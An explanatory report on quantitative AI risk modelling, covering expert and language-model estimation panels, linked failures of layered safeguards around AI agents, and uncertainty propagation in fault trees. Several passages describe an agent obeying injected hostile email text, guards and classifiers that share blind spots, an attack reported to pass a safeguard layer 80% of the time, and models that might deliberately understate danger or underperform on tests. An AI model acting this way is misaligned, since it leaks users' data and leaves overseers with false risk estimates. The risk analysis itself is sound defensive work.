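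The IDEA ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate") protocol is a shorter variant. Experts study the evidence and estimate individually, discuss the results as a group, and then revise their estimates individually. They use the discussion to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and don't have to agree. The facilitator then combines the final estimates mathematically. Although the protocol is shorter, SaferAI's experts still needed up to a month of part-time work to complete one risk model.

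Both procedures normally give each expert the same weight. Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows but the experts don't. For each seed question, an expert states a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible answers into four bins, which should capture the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. If the actual shares over N questions are s₁ to s₄ and the expected shares are p₁ to p₄, the analyst calculates

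D = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance, which comes from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Suppose three experts answer 20 seed questions each, and the truth falls into their four bins as follows:

| Truth in each bin | 90% ranges that hold the truth | Calibration score |
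|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 18 of 20 | 1 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 16 of 20 | 0.62 |
| 4, 6, 5, 5 | 11 of 20 | 0.0009 |

Cooke multiplies this score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. An expert therefore can't get a large weight by giving very wide ranges. The analyst can also set a minimum calibration score and give no weight to anyone below it. The third expert would then have no influence on the result.

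Whether weighting experts by their answers to seed questions improves accuracy depends on the questions. They must require the same knowledge as the real question, because someone who is well calibrated about email volumes may not be about language models. There must also be enough of them. With ten questions, an expert whose 90% ranges contain the true value 90% of the time has a 7% chance of missing three or more. An overconfident expert whose ranges contain it only 70% of the time has a 15% chance of missing at most one. A fair test of the weights must also use questions that weren't used to set them.

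Weighting experts by performance sometimes changes the result little. In one study, 22 specialists used Cooke's method to estimate how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. Lorenz and Fritz recombined their answers with equal weights and got a median of about 120 millimetres for 2050 under strong warming, close to the published performance-weighted figure. Nobody will know until 2050 which was more accurate. For a firm with six basic events and three available experts, finding good seed questions for E could be harder than estimating E, but a few practice questions with known answers would at least expose serious overconfidence.

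### Two groups, two answers

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) used the IDEA protocol in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* to estimate how AI changes one step of a cyberattack. In their scenario, a criminal group has got into a large company's systems with a targeted email and now has to develop and deploy malware. Professional forecasters had already put the group's chance of success without a language model at 25%. The experts estimated how much a model of a given ability would raise that chance.

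Murray and colleagues measured the model's ability by the hardest task it could reliably solve in Cybench, a collection of 40 hacking exercises. They chose five tasks, which the fastest human teams had solved in times ranging from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. The experts worked in two separate groups and spent 15 minutes on each task. They read the material and estimated alone for seven and a half minutes, discussed for five, and revised their estimates for two and a half.

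With the models available at the time, the experts put the attackers' chance of success at 30–35%. With a model that could solve the hardest exercises, they put it at 40–65%, but they disagreed more than this range shows. On the hardest task, the three remaining experts in one group gave final answers of 70%, 70% and 75%, while the two in the other both said 38%. The average is 58%, but no expert gave an answer close to that. The disagreement is proportionally larger when measured as an increase over the 25% baseline, with one group at 45 to 50 percentage points and the other at 13.

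The first group thought that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that could solve such exercises would help them greatly. The second thought the exercises were too tidy to be good evidence about real malware, which involves many connected problems at once. More exercises of the same kind would not settle this, because the groups disagreed about what success on them implies. Murray and colleagues recommend measuring the step more directly, for example by comparing how well people do it with and without a language model.

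Discussion may have corrected a misunderstanding by one expert, who changed their answer for the easiest task from 75% to 30%, close to everyone else's. Another expert moved from 40% to 55% on a harder task after seeing colleagues' answers of 55% and 60%, and it's hard to tell whether that was learning or conformity. By the last task, the members of each group agreed closely with one another, but the groups' answers were very different. With only one group, the result would have been either about 72% or about 38%, with little sign of doubt.

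Murray and colleagues' study was a small pilot. They invited twenty experts and got only five usable answers for the last task, partly because two experts misread the question. Some participants felt that taking the tasks in order of difficulty pushed them to raise their estimates each time. Several asked what defences the company had and how long the attackers had to succeed, so the event was not yet defined precisely enough to estimate.

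When experts disagree for good reasons, an analyst can keep their estimates separate instead of averaging them. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, each run of the simulation uses one randomly chosen expert's figures throughout, so the disagreement remains visible in the final result.

### Language models as estimators

Because human panels are slow and expensive, Lorenz and Fritz ran the Delphi method with language models in every role. A typical panel had five members, all using the same model but given different professional profiles, such as malware analyst or compliance officer. The model also acted as mediator and summarised the answers between rounds. Repeating the Murray workshop with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 took five minutes and cost $1.69.

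Lorenz and Fritz checked accuracy using questions with known answers. They gave panels the published success rates of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks, hid one result at a time, and asked for an estimate of it. For GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimates and true results was 0.91 to 0.98. The average error was about 4.5 to 6 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the mean of the other agents. Most of this accuracy disappeared when the researchers concealed the names of the agents and benchmarks, so the models were relying on knowledge of the agents and not just on patterns in the numbers.

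The ranges were much less reliable than the estimates, containing the true result in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz had asked for plausible ranges without specifying a confidence level, and they warn against reading these ranges as confidence intervals. If the errors follow a bell curve, the ranges would need to be 1.3 to 3.2 times as wide to contain the true result 90% of the time.

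A panel can agree and still give a poor range. In another of their experiments, panellists with different profiles but the same underlying model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average before seeing the mediator's summary and by 0.5 afterwards. Panellists with the same profile but different models differed by 4.8 points before and 4.4 afterwards. Five profiles on one model are therefore closer to one opinion than to five, and adding a second model contributes more than adding a sixth profile.

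The benchmark questions were also easier than most questions in a risk model, because the panels could see how similar agents had scored. No comparable scores exist for E. In the repeat of the Murray workshop, GPT-5.1's estimates were on average within 5 points of those from the more worried human group, while Opus 4.1's were about 13 points away and usually higher. The two human groups differed from each other by almost 17 points.

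Open-ended counts were the hardest to estimate. In a ransomware scenario that started from ten criminal groups, human experts thought a very capable language model would raise the number to 30. GPT-5.1's estimate was 27 and Opus 4.1's was 175. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) found the opposite error in its own panels, whose estimates of quantities were up to 70% below the human ones, which could make the estimate of total risk too low. For the office agent, the number of hostile emails a year is also an open-ended count.

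Some may also object in principle to AI systems estimating the risk of AI systems. If the estimator and the office agent run on the same model, the estimator may fail to recognise a weakness in the agent. An attacker could hide instructions in the incident reports that the estimator reads, just as in the emails that the agent reads. A model might even deliberately understate the danger.

One reply is that human experts have blind spots and interests too, and that a panel of models is easier to examine. An analyst can rerun it on another developer's model, remove a piece of evidence to see what changes, and read the reasoning. Lorenz and Fritz examined their panels after getting strangely low estimates for ransom payments. The briefing listed an average payment of $550,000 and said that 30% of victims pay. Four of the five members of each panel had multiplied the two and started from $165,000,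 although the question was meant to cover only victims who pay. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every panellist started close to $550,000.

This reply works well against ignorance and misreading, which tend to show up as disagreement between models or as errors on questions with known answers. It is weaker against a blind spot that all the models share, and weaker still against deliberate understatement, because a model could answer the checkable questions accurately and understate the others. Written explanations give limited protection. In the ransom case, Opus 4.1 mentioned the $165,000 in its reasoning traces, the text it produced before answering, but not in the reasons it gave the panel.

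The firm could use language models to challenge its range for E of 0.05 to 0.5. It would give two models from different developers the staff error records and the exact definition of the event, and ask for reasons why E might lie outside that range. The briefing should use numbers instead of probability words, because models interpret some of those words differently from people. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) found that 19 models took "possible" to mean 51% on average, against 37% for people, and that most also gave "unlikely" a higher number than people do. If either model gave a good reason to go beyond either end of the range, the firm would widen it, but the firm would not narrow it just because the models agreed.

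## What happens at AND and OR gates when failures are linked?

The firm could estimate the probabilities of all six basic events correctly and still get the chance of a leak wrong, because the simple gate formulas assume that the events are independent. If whatever causes one failure also makes another more likely, the chance of both is higher than the product of their probabilities. The effect on the leak estimate depends on where the two failures sit in the tree, which is easiest to see from the minimal cut sets.

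### Routes to a leak

The office agent's three minimal cut sets are hostile text, the agent's obedience to it and a filter failure (I-M-F, 1.5%); an addressing error and a filter failure (E-F, 6%); and a credential theft that nobody notices (K-D, 2%). An addressing error, a filter failure and a theft together also cause a leak, but that set is not minimal because the first two are enough.

In a small tree, an analyst can find the sets by writing "and" as multiplication and "or" as addition, then multiplying out the brackets. The email branch is (I × M + E) × F, which expands to I × M × F + E × F. The credentials branch adds K × D.

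Adding the three probabilities always overestimates the total because it double counts the overlaps. Here the sum is 9.5%, while the exact answer is 9.1%. Stamatelatos and colleagues suggest checking the size of this error by calculating the overlap between each pair of sets. The overlaps total 0.45%, and subtracting them leaves 9.05%, very close to the exact answer. They advise using a more accurate method once the sum passes 10%. If M were 99.5%, as it would be with fifty independent hostile emails a year, the sum would be 22.9% and the exact answer 19.6%.

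F appears in two of the sets, but the firm has only one filter, so the tree must treat it as one event. An analyst who gave it two names would be modelling two filters that fail independently. At an OR gate this mistake only raises the estimated chance of a leak from 9.1% to 9.3%, but at an AND gate it is serious. Suppose the mail server runs the filter a second time on every message, with the same rules. The second run misses whatever the first one missed, so the chance of a leak by email stays at 7.2%. If the analyst called the two runs F₁ and F₂ and multiplied 0.3 by 0.3, the estimate would fall to 2.2%, and the firm would wrongly believe that the second run had reduced its risk.

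### Two safeguards that each fail one time in ten

Most pairs of safeguards are neither identical nor completely unrelated. Take two that each fail 10% of the time, where harm follows only if both fail. If they are independent, both fail 1% of the time. If the analyst knows nothing about the link, the rules of probability only narrow the answer to a range:

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(p, q)

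The probability that both of these safeguards fail ranges from 0, if the second catches everything the first misses, to 10%, if the second fails whenever the first does. Dung and Mai (2025) make the same calculation in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* for ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail once in ten billion cases if they are independent, and once in ten if they are completely linked.

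To choose a value inside the range, reliability engineers often use the beta-factor model, which *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) credits to Fleming. The model divides each safeguard's failures into two parts. A fraction β comes from common causes that defeat all the safeguards at once, and the rest happen independently. For two safeguards with the same failure probability p:

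P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If a tenth of failures are shared, this gives 0.01 + 0.09², or 1.8%, nearly twice the independent figure. Adding a third safeguard also helps much less than independence would suggest:

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Both of two fail | All of three fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

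The joint failure probability can't fall below βp, which is 1% in the second row, however many safeguards the firm adds. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies the model to three AI agents that vote on an answer and finds another such limit, because the mechanism that combines the votes can fail and extra agents don't protect against that.

Shared causes matter more as safeguards improve. With β at 10%, two safeguards that each fail 10% of the time are 1.8 times as likely to fail together as they would be if their failures were independent. For two that each fail 1% of the time, the ratio is about eleven. In an example from Stamatelatos and colleagues, three components each fail once in a thousand cases. If 1% of those failures have a common cause, all three fail together about once in 100,000 cases instead of once in a billion.

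A positive link, in which one failure makes the other more likely, raises the output of an AND gate but lowers that of an OR gate, by a much smaller factor. The chance that at least one of the two safeguards fails is 19% if they are independent, and between 10% and 20% whatever the link. A positive link can therefore roughly halve the output of this OR gate, compared with a possible tenfold increase at the AND gate.

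In the office tree, links between routes are therefore fairly harmless, unlike links within a route. Hostile text and stolen credentials belong to different routes. If the same criminals were behind both, so that thefts happened only in years with hostile text, the chance of a leak would fall from 9.06% to 9.03%, because slightly more years would have two leaks. The probabilities of the cut sets would still add up to 9.5%, and the chance of a leak can't exceed that sum, however the routes are linked to one another.

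Addressing errors and filter failures belong to the same route. The agent and the filter might both use an out-of-date contact list to decide who counts as an outsider. A message sent to a former client because of the list would then pass the filter for the same reason. If causes like this accounted for a tenth of E, with E and F unchanged overall, the chance of a leak would rise from 9.1% to 10.1%. If the filter missed every message that the agent misaddressed, the chance would rise to about 22%.

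A link between failures can also change which route deserves the most attention. An attacker who gets the agent to obey may also get it to disguise the data before sending it. If the filter missed 80% of these disguised messages instead of 30%, the probability of the hostile-text route would rise from 1.5% to 4%, above the 2% for stolen credentials.

### Where the links come from

According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, β is usually around 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher when components share their environment, design or maintenance. An agent and its safeguards often share all three.

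*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies the beta-factor model to an AI system and the AI that audits it. The two may share components such as the underlying model, training data, tool connections and hosting. If a guard runs on the same model family as the agent, an injected instruction that takes over the agent tends to deceive the guard too.

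Ordinary administration can also link failures. One careless change to a server might expose the agent's credentials and switch off the log that would have revealed their theft. If one employee both approved outgoing messages and reviewed whatever the filter flagged, fatigue would weaken both checks on the same messages. Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend always giving a human error that can disable several components its own event in the tree, with the same name everywhere it appears.

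Safeguards with no parts in common can still fail together. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson on twenty-seven versions of a program, written independently to one specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later theorists attributed this to some inputs being hard for everyone. Replacing a shared model removes one source of linked failures, but safeguards can still fail together on hard inputs.

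The most direct evidence on agents comes from a test of checks that decide whether an agent's next action may go ahead. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, used 560 actions that should have been blocked and compared a set of 174 pattern-matching rules with four language models acting as judges. These are the results for two of the pairs:

| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, as measured |
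|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Fitting the beta-factor model to the two judges gives a β of about 46%, far above the usual range for equipment. Both judges came from Anthropic, but pairing judges from different developers helped little. Combining two different methods worked much better than combining two models. Yang could not establish how much of the link between judges was due to hard cases, and the estimates ranged from 32% to 62% depending on how difficulty was measured.

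The result for rules is encouraging but doesn't show that they are independent of the judges. Only seven actions got past both checks in that pair, too few for a precise estimate, and none of the four pairings of rules with a judge met the standard for independence that Yang had set before the final analysis. The rules also missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a collection covering areas they weren't written for, so they can be a weak safeguard even if their failures aren't linked to the judges' failures. The test didn't include an attacker who studied the checks and wrote actions to pass them.

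Measuring how failures are linked between pairs of safeguards may not be enough for longer chains. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 67 models attempted 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on the same 17. Those 17 are 5.2% of the problems, about twice the share expected from the links between pairs of models.

### Do two layers "fail independently"?

Auto mode, the strongest set of safeguards in Anthropic's browser tests of Claude Opus 5, has two layers. Probes inspect the data coming into the model, and a classifier blocks dangerous actions going out. Anthropic claims in the system card that "the two layers fail independently". It also says that an attack has to defeat both layers to succeed. This second claim describes an AND gate, and it would be true even if every attack that passed the first layer also passed the second. Multiplying the two failure rates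 is justified only if the layers are independent, meaning that passing one does not make an attack any more likely to pass the other.

The positions of the layers do somewhat support the claim. A probe can miss an instruction because of its wording, but the classifier evaluates the resulting action, and sending a customer list to a stranger looks dangerous however the request was phrased. The two layers at least check different things. In a sense, so did Yang's rules and judges, which evaluated the same action by different methods.

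But some attacks could be hard for both. If an injected email asks the agent to send an invoice file to a supplier's new address, both the text and the action look like normal business. The layers may also share technical weaknesses. In an engineering post, Anthropic describes auto mode as handing approvals to "model-based classifiers", and models can share blind spots. One wrong setting could turn off both layers. A key unanswered question listed in *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) is whether the protective layers around agents fail independently enough to provide real assurance.

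The published results don't show whether auto mode's two layers, the probes and the classifier, fail independently. Anthropic gives rates for the probes alone in coding and computer use, and for both layers together in the browser, but none for the classifier alone. The two layers' separate rates therefore can't be multiplied and compared with the joint rate.

The same joint failure rate can come from layers that fail independently or from layers whose failures are completely linked. Without safeguards, attackers succeeded against the earlier Opus 4.8 in 81 browser scenarios, and with both layers on they succeeded in one. Two independent layers that each missed a ninth of those scenarios would produce this result, because 1/9 × 1/9 is 1/81. So would two completely linked layers that each missed one scenario in 81. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to pay for both, because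 removing one layer would raise the expected number of successful attacks from one to nine if the layers were independent, but would not change it if they were completely linked.

A firm that only wants to know how often attacks get through doesn't need to resolve this. It can test the layers together and enter the result in the tree as a single event, "both layers miss the attack", which already accounts for any link between them. Multiplying the results of separate tests takes less testing but can produce false precision. If each layer had stopped every attack in its own test of 129 scenarios, the upper bound for each would be 2.3%, and the product would be 0.05%. A joint test would need more than 5,000 scenarios without a failure to support a bound that low.

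To learn what each layer contributes, the firm should run every test attack through both layers, even when the first blocks it, and record both results. It can then calculate how often the second layer fails on attacks that the first missed. This is the rate to use at an AND gate, and the second layer's overall failure rate can be a poor estimate of it. When Yang added a pack of rules for cloud services, the rule layer's misses fell by a fifth, but the rules and judges together caught exactly the same actions as before, because the judges already caught everything relevant that the new rules caught.

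A joint test still covers only the attacks it includes. Willison (2026) reported in August that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on Opus 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Rehberger said the attack got past auto mode 80% of the time.

### Modelling a shared cause

In the beta-factor model, a common cause defeats every safeguard whenever it occurs. Many real causes only make failure more likely, and a Bayesian network can represent these. It is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and a table for each event gives its probability under every combination of its direct causes.

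Return to the two safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, and suppose that one attack in ten uses an unfamiliar disguise. Each safeguard misses 55% of the disguised attacks and 5% of the others, which still averages 10%. If the disguise is the only link, the safeguards fail independently within each group, so the chance that both miss is:

0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05² = 3.25%

Analysts can also use the network to reason backwards from a failure. Once the first safeguard has missed an attack, the chance that the attack was disguised rises from 10% to 55%, and the chance that the second safeguard will miss it rises from 10% to 32.5%.

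However, the network needs more guesses. An event with n yes-or-no causes needs a table of 2ⁿ probabilities, so five causes require 32. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that most current models of AI risk assume independence, which they call "rarely justified". But they also point out that ten parameters have 45 pairs to consider, and that modelling the links can add parameters so uncertain that they cancel the benefit.

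Minimal cut sets reduce the number of links to estimate. The office agent's six basic events form fifteen pairs, but only five lie within a cut set, where a positive link could raise the total. Two of the five, I-M and K-D, need no extra parameter, because the table already defines M as the chance of obedience given that hostile text arrives, and D as the chance that a theft goes unnoticed given that it happens. The estimator only has to estimate each probability under its stated condition, allowing in D for the possibility that whatever exposed the credentials may also have disabled the log.

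The other three pairs all involve the filter. The firm can handle them by replacing the single F with two estimates, one for messages an attacker has shaped and one for messages the agent has misaddressed on its own. Sending random dummy records through the filter would measure neither. For the second estimate, the firm would need to test the filter on the kinds of messages the agent tends to misaddress.

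## How does uncertainty in the inputs carry through to the final estimate?

Even after the firm has dealt with linked failures, each of the office agent's six probabilities is still a guess. For E, the yearly chance of an addressing error, the firm arrived at a 90% range of 0.05 to 0.5. Suppose it has drawn up ranges for the other five in the same way:

| Basic event | Estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
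| I: hostile text arrives | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| M: the agent obeys it | 0.1 | 0.02 to 0.4 |
| E: the agent makes an addressing error | 0.2 | 0.05 to 0.5 |
| F: the filter fails | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.6 |
| K: someone steals the credentials | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.2 |
| D: the theft goes unnoticed | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.7 |

The simplest way to carry these ranges up the tree is to calculate the estimate twice, once with every input at its low end and once with every input at its high end. The chance of a leak comes out at 0.7% and 48%, a 65-fold difference.

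### Every input low, then every input high

Two calculations, one with all six probabilities at their low values and one with all six at their high values, give the full range of the estimate, because raising any of the probabilities never lowers the chance of a leak. This holds for any tree that contains only AND and OR gates.

In some risk models, checking only the ends of an input's range misses the worst case. Suppose two independent checks each fail with probability p, and the analyst wants the chance that they disagree, which is 2p(1 − p). If p lies between 0.2 and 0.8, that chance is 32% at both ends of the range but 50% when p is 0.5.

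The interval method needs very few assumptions. The analyst doesn't have to decide which values inside a range are more likely, or whether someone who is too optimistic about one input is too optimistic about the others. *Dependence in Probabilistic Modeling, Dempster-Shafer Theory, and Probability Bounds Analysis*, by Ferson and colleagues, reviews ways to allow for such links in more refined calculations, including when the analyst knows little about them.

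Combining the extremes of all six inputs gives a very wide interval, from 0.7% to 48%. Each input has a 5% chance of lying above its high end, so if the errors are independent, the chance that all six do is about one in 64 million. The interval is therefore much wider than a 90% range for the chance of a leak. The true chance could still fall outside it, because the probability that all six ranges contain their true values is only 0.9⁶, or 53%. In most of the remaining cases, though, one input lies slightly outside its range and the other five keep the result inside the interval.

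Some analysts estimate the highest and lowest possible results by drawing random values from each input's range. Faes (2025), in *Avoiding Two Common Pitfalls in Uncertainty Propagation*, warns that this badly underestimates the worst case. If the firm drew 10,000 sets of six values, with every value in each range equally likely, there would be only a 1% chance that any set had all six values in the top tenth of their ranges. The practice also confuses an interval with a uniform distribution. An interval means only that the true value lies somewhere between the ends, while a uniform distribution also assumes that every value between them is equally likely.

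### Monte Carlo simulation

To get a 90% range for the leak itself, the firm has to describe which values of each input are more plausible, using a probability distribution. It can then run a Monte Carlo simulation:

1. Draw one random value for each of the six inputs from its distribution.
2. Put the six values through the gates to get one chance of a leak, and record it.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
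4. Sort the results. The 500th and the 9,500th are the ends of the 90% range, and the average of all 10,000 is the mean.

One draw might give I = 0.6, M = 0.05, E = 0.3, F = 0.2, K = 0.02 and D = 0.5, which makes the chance of a leak 7.4%. Each run produces a probability like this one, not a simulated year in which data leaks or stays safe, so the spread of the results reflects the firm's lack of knowledge about the inputs. More runs reduce the simulation's random noise but can't reduce that lack of knowledge.

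The choice of distribution affects the answer. A normal distribution, the ordinary bell curve, is a poor choice for a small probability because it extends below zero. With a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.16, which roughly describes E, about one draw in ten would be negative. Analysts mostly use one of three alternatives:

- The beta distribution stays between 0 and 1, so it suits probabilities.
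- The PERT distribution is a beta curve stretched between a lowest value a and a highest value b, with a most likely value m. Its mean is (a + 4m + b)/6. It suits quantities such as the number of attackers, which have no natural upper limit of 1.
- The lognormal distribution is the curve already used to widen the range for E, on which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. It suits guesses that could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction.

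A lognormal distribution can produce values above 1, which are impossible for a probability. For F, with a range of 0.1 to 0.6, only about one draw in 200 exceeds 1, and the analyst can set those draws to 1. For a probability with a median of 0.3 that could be wrong by a factor of ten, almost a fifth of draws would exceed 1, so the analyst needs a different distribution.

With a beta curve for I and lognormal curves for the other five inputs, the 90% range for the chance of a leak is roughly 2.5% to 24%. That range is still tenfold, but much narrower than 0.7% to 48%, because a high value for one input usually comes with middling or low values for others.

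The mean is just under 10%, slightly above the original 9.1%. The lognormal curves fitted to the ranges for M and K have means of 0.135 and 0.068, but the firm estimated averages of 0.1 and 0.05, so its ranges imply higher averages than it estimated. The firm trusts its averages more and keeps 9.1% as its central estimate.

If the firm had treated the ends of the ranges as absolute limits on the true values, it could have fitted PERT curves with exactly the means in the table. The final estimate would then have a mean of 9.1%, but its 90% range would shrink to about 4% to 16%. The range would be narrower only because the firm had ruled out values to which it had given a 10% chance.

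### Error factors at the gates

Simulation doesn't make it obvious where the uncertainty in the result comes from, and large fault trees take a lot of computing time (El‐Shanawany, Ardron and Walker, 2018, *Lognormal Approximations of Fault Tree Uncertainty Distributions*). When the inputs are lognormal, much of the calculation can be done on a pocket calculator instead.

The calculation uses the error factor, which is the 95th percentile divided by the median. An input with a median of 2% and an error factor of 3 has a 90% range from 0.67% to 6%. At an AND gate the probabilities multiply, so their logarithms add, and independent errors in the logarithms partly cancel. The median of the product is the product of the medians, and its error factor is:

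EF = exp(√((ln EF₁)² + (ln EF₂)² + … + (ln EFₙ)²))

Three independent inputs with an error factor of 3 each give a product with an error factor of 6.7. If the same mistake makes all three too high or all three too low, their errors don't cancel, and the error factor is 3 × 3 × 3, or 27.

In the office example, the estimate for the stolen-credentials route is K multiplied by D. K has an error factor of 4.5 and D has an error factor of 1.9. Their product has a median of 1.7% and an error factor of 5.1, which gives a 90% range from 0.3% to 8.5%. Most of that uncertainty comes from K. If the firm learned the exact value of D, the error factor would fall only from 5.1 to 4.5.

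OR gates behave more like addition, so the largest branch usually contributes most of the uncertainty. If the true value of E were a third of the estimate or three times it, the chance of a leak would be 5.3% or 20%. The same errors in M would give 8.3% or 11.4%, because M affects only the smallest of the three routes. When several branches are of similar size and their errors are independent, the errors partly cancel. For example, if four equal branches each have a standard deviation of half their mean, the standard deviation of their total is a quarter of its mean.

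The worst results may come from a branch other than the one that is largest on average. The addressing-error branch averages 6%, three times as much as the stolen-credentials branch. But the stolen-credentials branch has a 5% chance of contributing more than 8.5%, and in some simulated runs it contributes the most.

### Mean, median and best guess

On a lognormal curve the mean is higher than the median, because a value ten times the median pulls the average up by much more than a value a tenth of the median pulls it down. The gap grows quickly with the error factor:

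| Error factor | Mean ÷ median | Mean of p² ÷ (mean of p)² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 7.1 |

The middle column shows the factor by which an estimate is too low if someone enters a median in the tree instead of a mean. The last column applies when two safeguards have the same uncertain failure rate p.

In *Uncertainty Estimation Cheat Sheet for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Britton, Al Hassan and Ring, engineers working for NASA, start from a reported failure rate of 50 per million hours and an error factor of 9. The mean rate is 50 if the reported figure is the mean, 122 if it is the median, and 727 if it is the most likely value. In a hypothetical choice between a proven spacecraft component and a redundant replacement, which option looked safer depended on which of the three the analyst assumed.

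Britton and colleagues also warn against a practice that makes a risk look smaller as knowledge gets worse. An analyst who is unsure about a source may keep its figure as the mean and raise the error factor. Raising the error factor from 3 to 9 then lowers the median from 40 to 20, which shifts most of the distribution downwards. They recommend keeping the median fixed instead, so that the mean rises with uncertainty. This is sensible when the figure came from an expert's middle estimate. But a figure from a large body of data on comparable systems may already be a mean, and raising it would count the same failures twice.

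For a decision about one year in one office, the firm needs the mean of the result, for the same reason that its table uses means for the inputs. If the errors are independent, the firm can calculate this mean without a simulation. Each input appears only once in the office formula, so putting the six input means through the gates gives the exact mean. The PERT curves therefore give the same 9.1% as the table alone.

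### One error in several places

Multiplying the average failure rates gives the wrong answer when two inputs share an error. Suppose a firm puts two copies of a new guard on separate systems, and harm follows only if both fail. The guard's failure rate is unknown but equally likely to be 1% or 19%, so each copy fails 10% of the time on average. Multiplying the averages gives a 1% chance that both fail. But both copies have the same failure rate, whichever it is, so the right answer is the average of 0.01² and 0.19², which is about 1.8%.

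The two copies fail independently at any given failure rate, but they share the same rate, and the firm doesn't know what it is. This shared uncertainty raises the joint probability just as a shared cause would. If the rate is lognormal with an error factor of 10, the mean joint probability is 7.1 times the product of the means. Nuclear engineers call this state-of-knowledge correlation, and guidance from EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, covers it as part of describing the uncertainty in a plant's inputs.

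In a simulation, the analyst can easily fix this by drawing one value for the shared rate and using it everywhere the rate applies. The common mistake is to draw a new value for each use, which lets a bad draw in one place offset a good draw in another. For errors that are only partly shared, the analyst can use a copula, a function that makes two inputs tend to come out high or low together without changing the distribution of either. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) proposes copulas for chains of tasks that mix AI with other systems, such as forecasting demand, picking goods in a warehouse and delivering them.

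For the office agent, the most likely source of shared error is the person making the estimates. If one employee supplied all six ranges and is generally too relaxed about AI, all six will be too low. In the extreme case of fully shared error, every input reaches its 95th percentile at the same time, and the 90% range for a leak becomes 0.7% to 48%. The two simple calculations at the start therefore also show how wrong the estimate could be in a realistic case, where a single bias affects every input.

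### SaferAI's cyberattack models

SaferAI, a research group, has carried out the most detailed published exercise of this kind for AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* sets out six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios. Combining types of attacker, target and attack gave 560 possibilities for cybercrime, which the researchers cut to nine.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. The chance of success is itself a product of steps, each estimated on the assumption that the previous one succeeded.
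3. Estimate all of these for attackers without useful AI.
4. Choose tests of AI ability that bear on each factor. SaferAI used Cybench and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve test problems up to a given difficulty.
6. Fit distributions to the answers and run a Monte Carlo simulation to get the expected damage per year.

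SaferAI fits beta curves to the probabilities and PERT curves to the quantities. It treats an expert's lowest and highest values as percentiles, based on the confidence the expert gave, and lets the PERT curve extend beyond them. This avoids the artificial narrowing that the office firm would get from treating those values as hard limits.

Using one expert's figures throughout each run also preserves some of the error those figures share. Suppose one expert expects 10 attackers with a 10% chance of success each, and another expects 30 attackers with a 30% chance. Using one expert at a time gives an average of five successes. Drawing each figure from either expert at random gives an average of four, because some runs pair one expert's low figure with the other's high one.

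Within one expert's ranges, however, the simulation draws each factor's value independently of the others. The paper acknowledges that more criminals might attack if success became more likely, but its calculation omits this effect and any route to success that the researchers didn't think of. Both omissions tend to make the estimated damage too low.

A larger shared error could come from the AI tests. If testers fail to draw out a model's full abilities, or the model deliberately underperforms, every factor that depends on the test scores will be too low. According to the methodology paper, this possibility would probably outweigh every other parameter if it were modelled, but the nine models don't include it.

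In seven of nine scenarios, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* estimates higher expected damage with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI, and higher still with a hypothetical AI that could solve every test problem. The largest increase from existing AI was in phishing by amateurs. No single factor accounted for the increases across the scenarios or for most of the uncertainty, so better data on one factor, such as the number of attackers, would still leave the totals uncertain.

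Human experts estimated only one full scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied the estimates of AI's effect in the other eight. In the scenario that both estimated, the humans estimated a much larger increase in damage than Claude did, in places more than ten times as large. The humans' uncertainty also grew with the AI's ability, while Claude's showed no clear pattern.

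The human experts' distribution was so skewed that more than three-quarters of the simulated runs fell below its mean. A lognormal distribution is this skewed only when its error factor is above about 9. The expected damage therefore depended mostly on a minority of very bad runs, where the experts had the least evidence.

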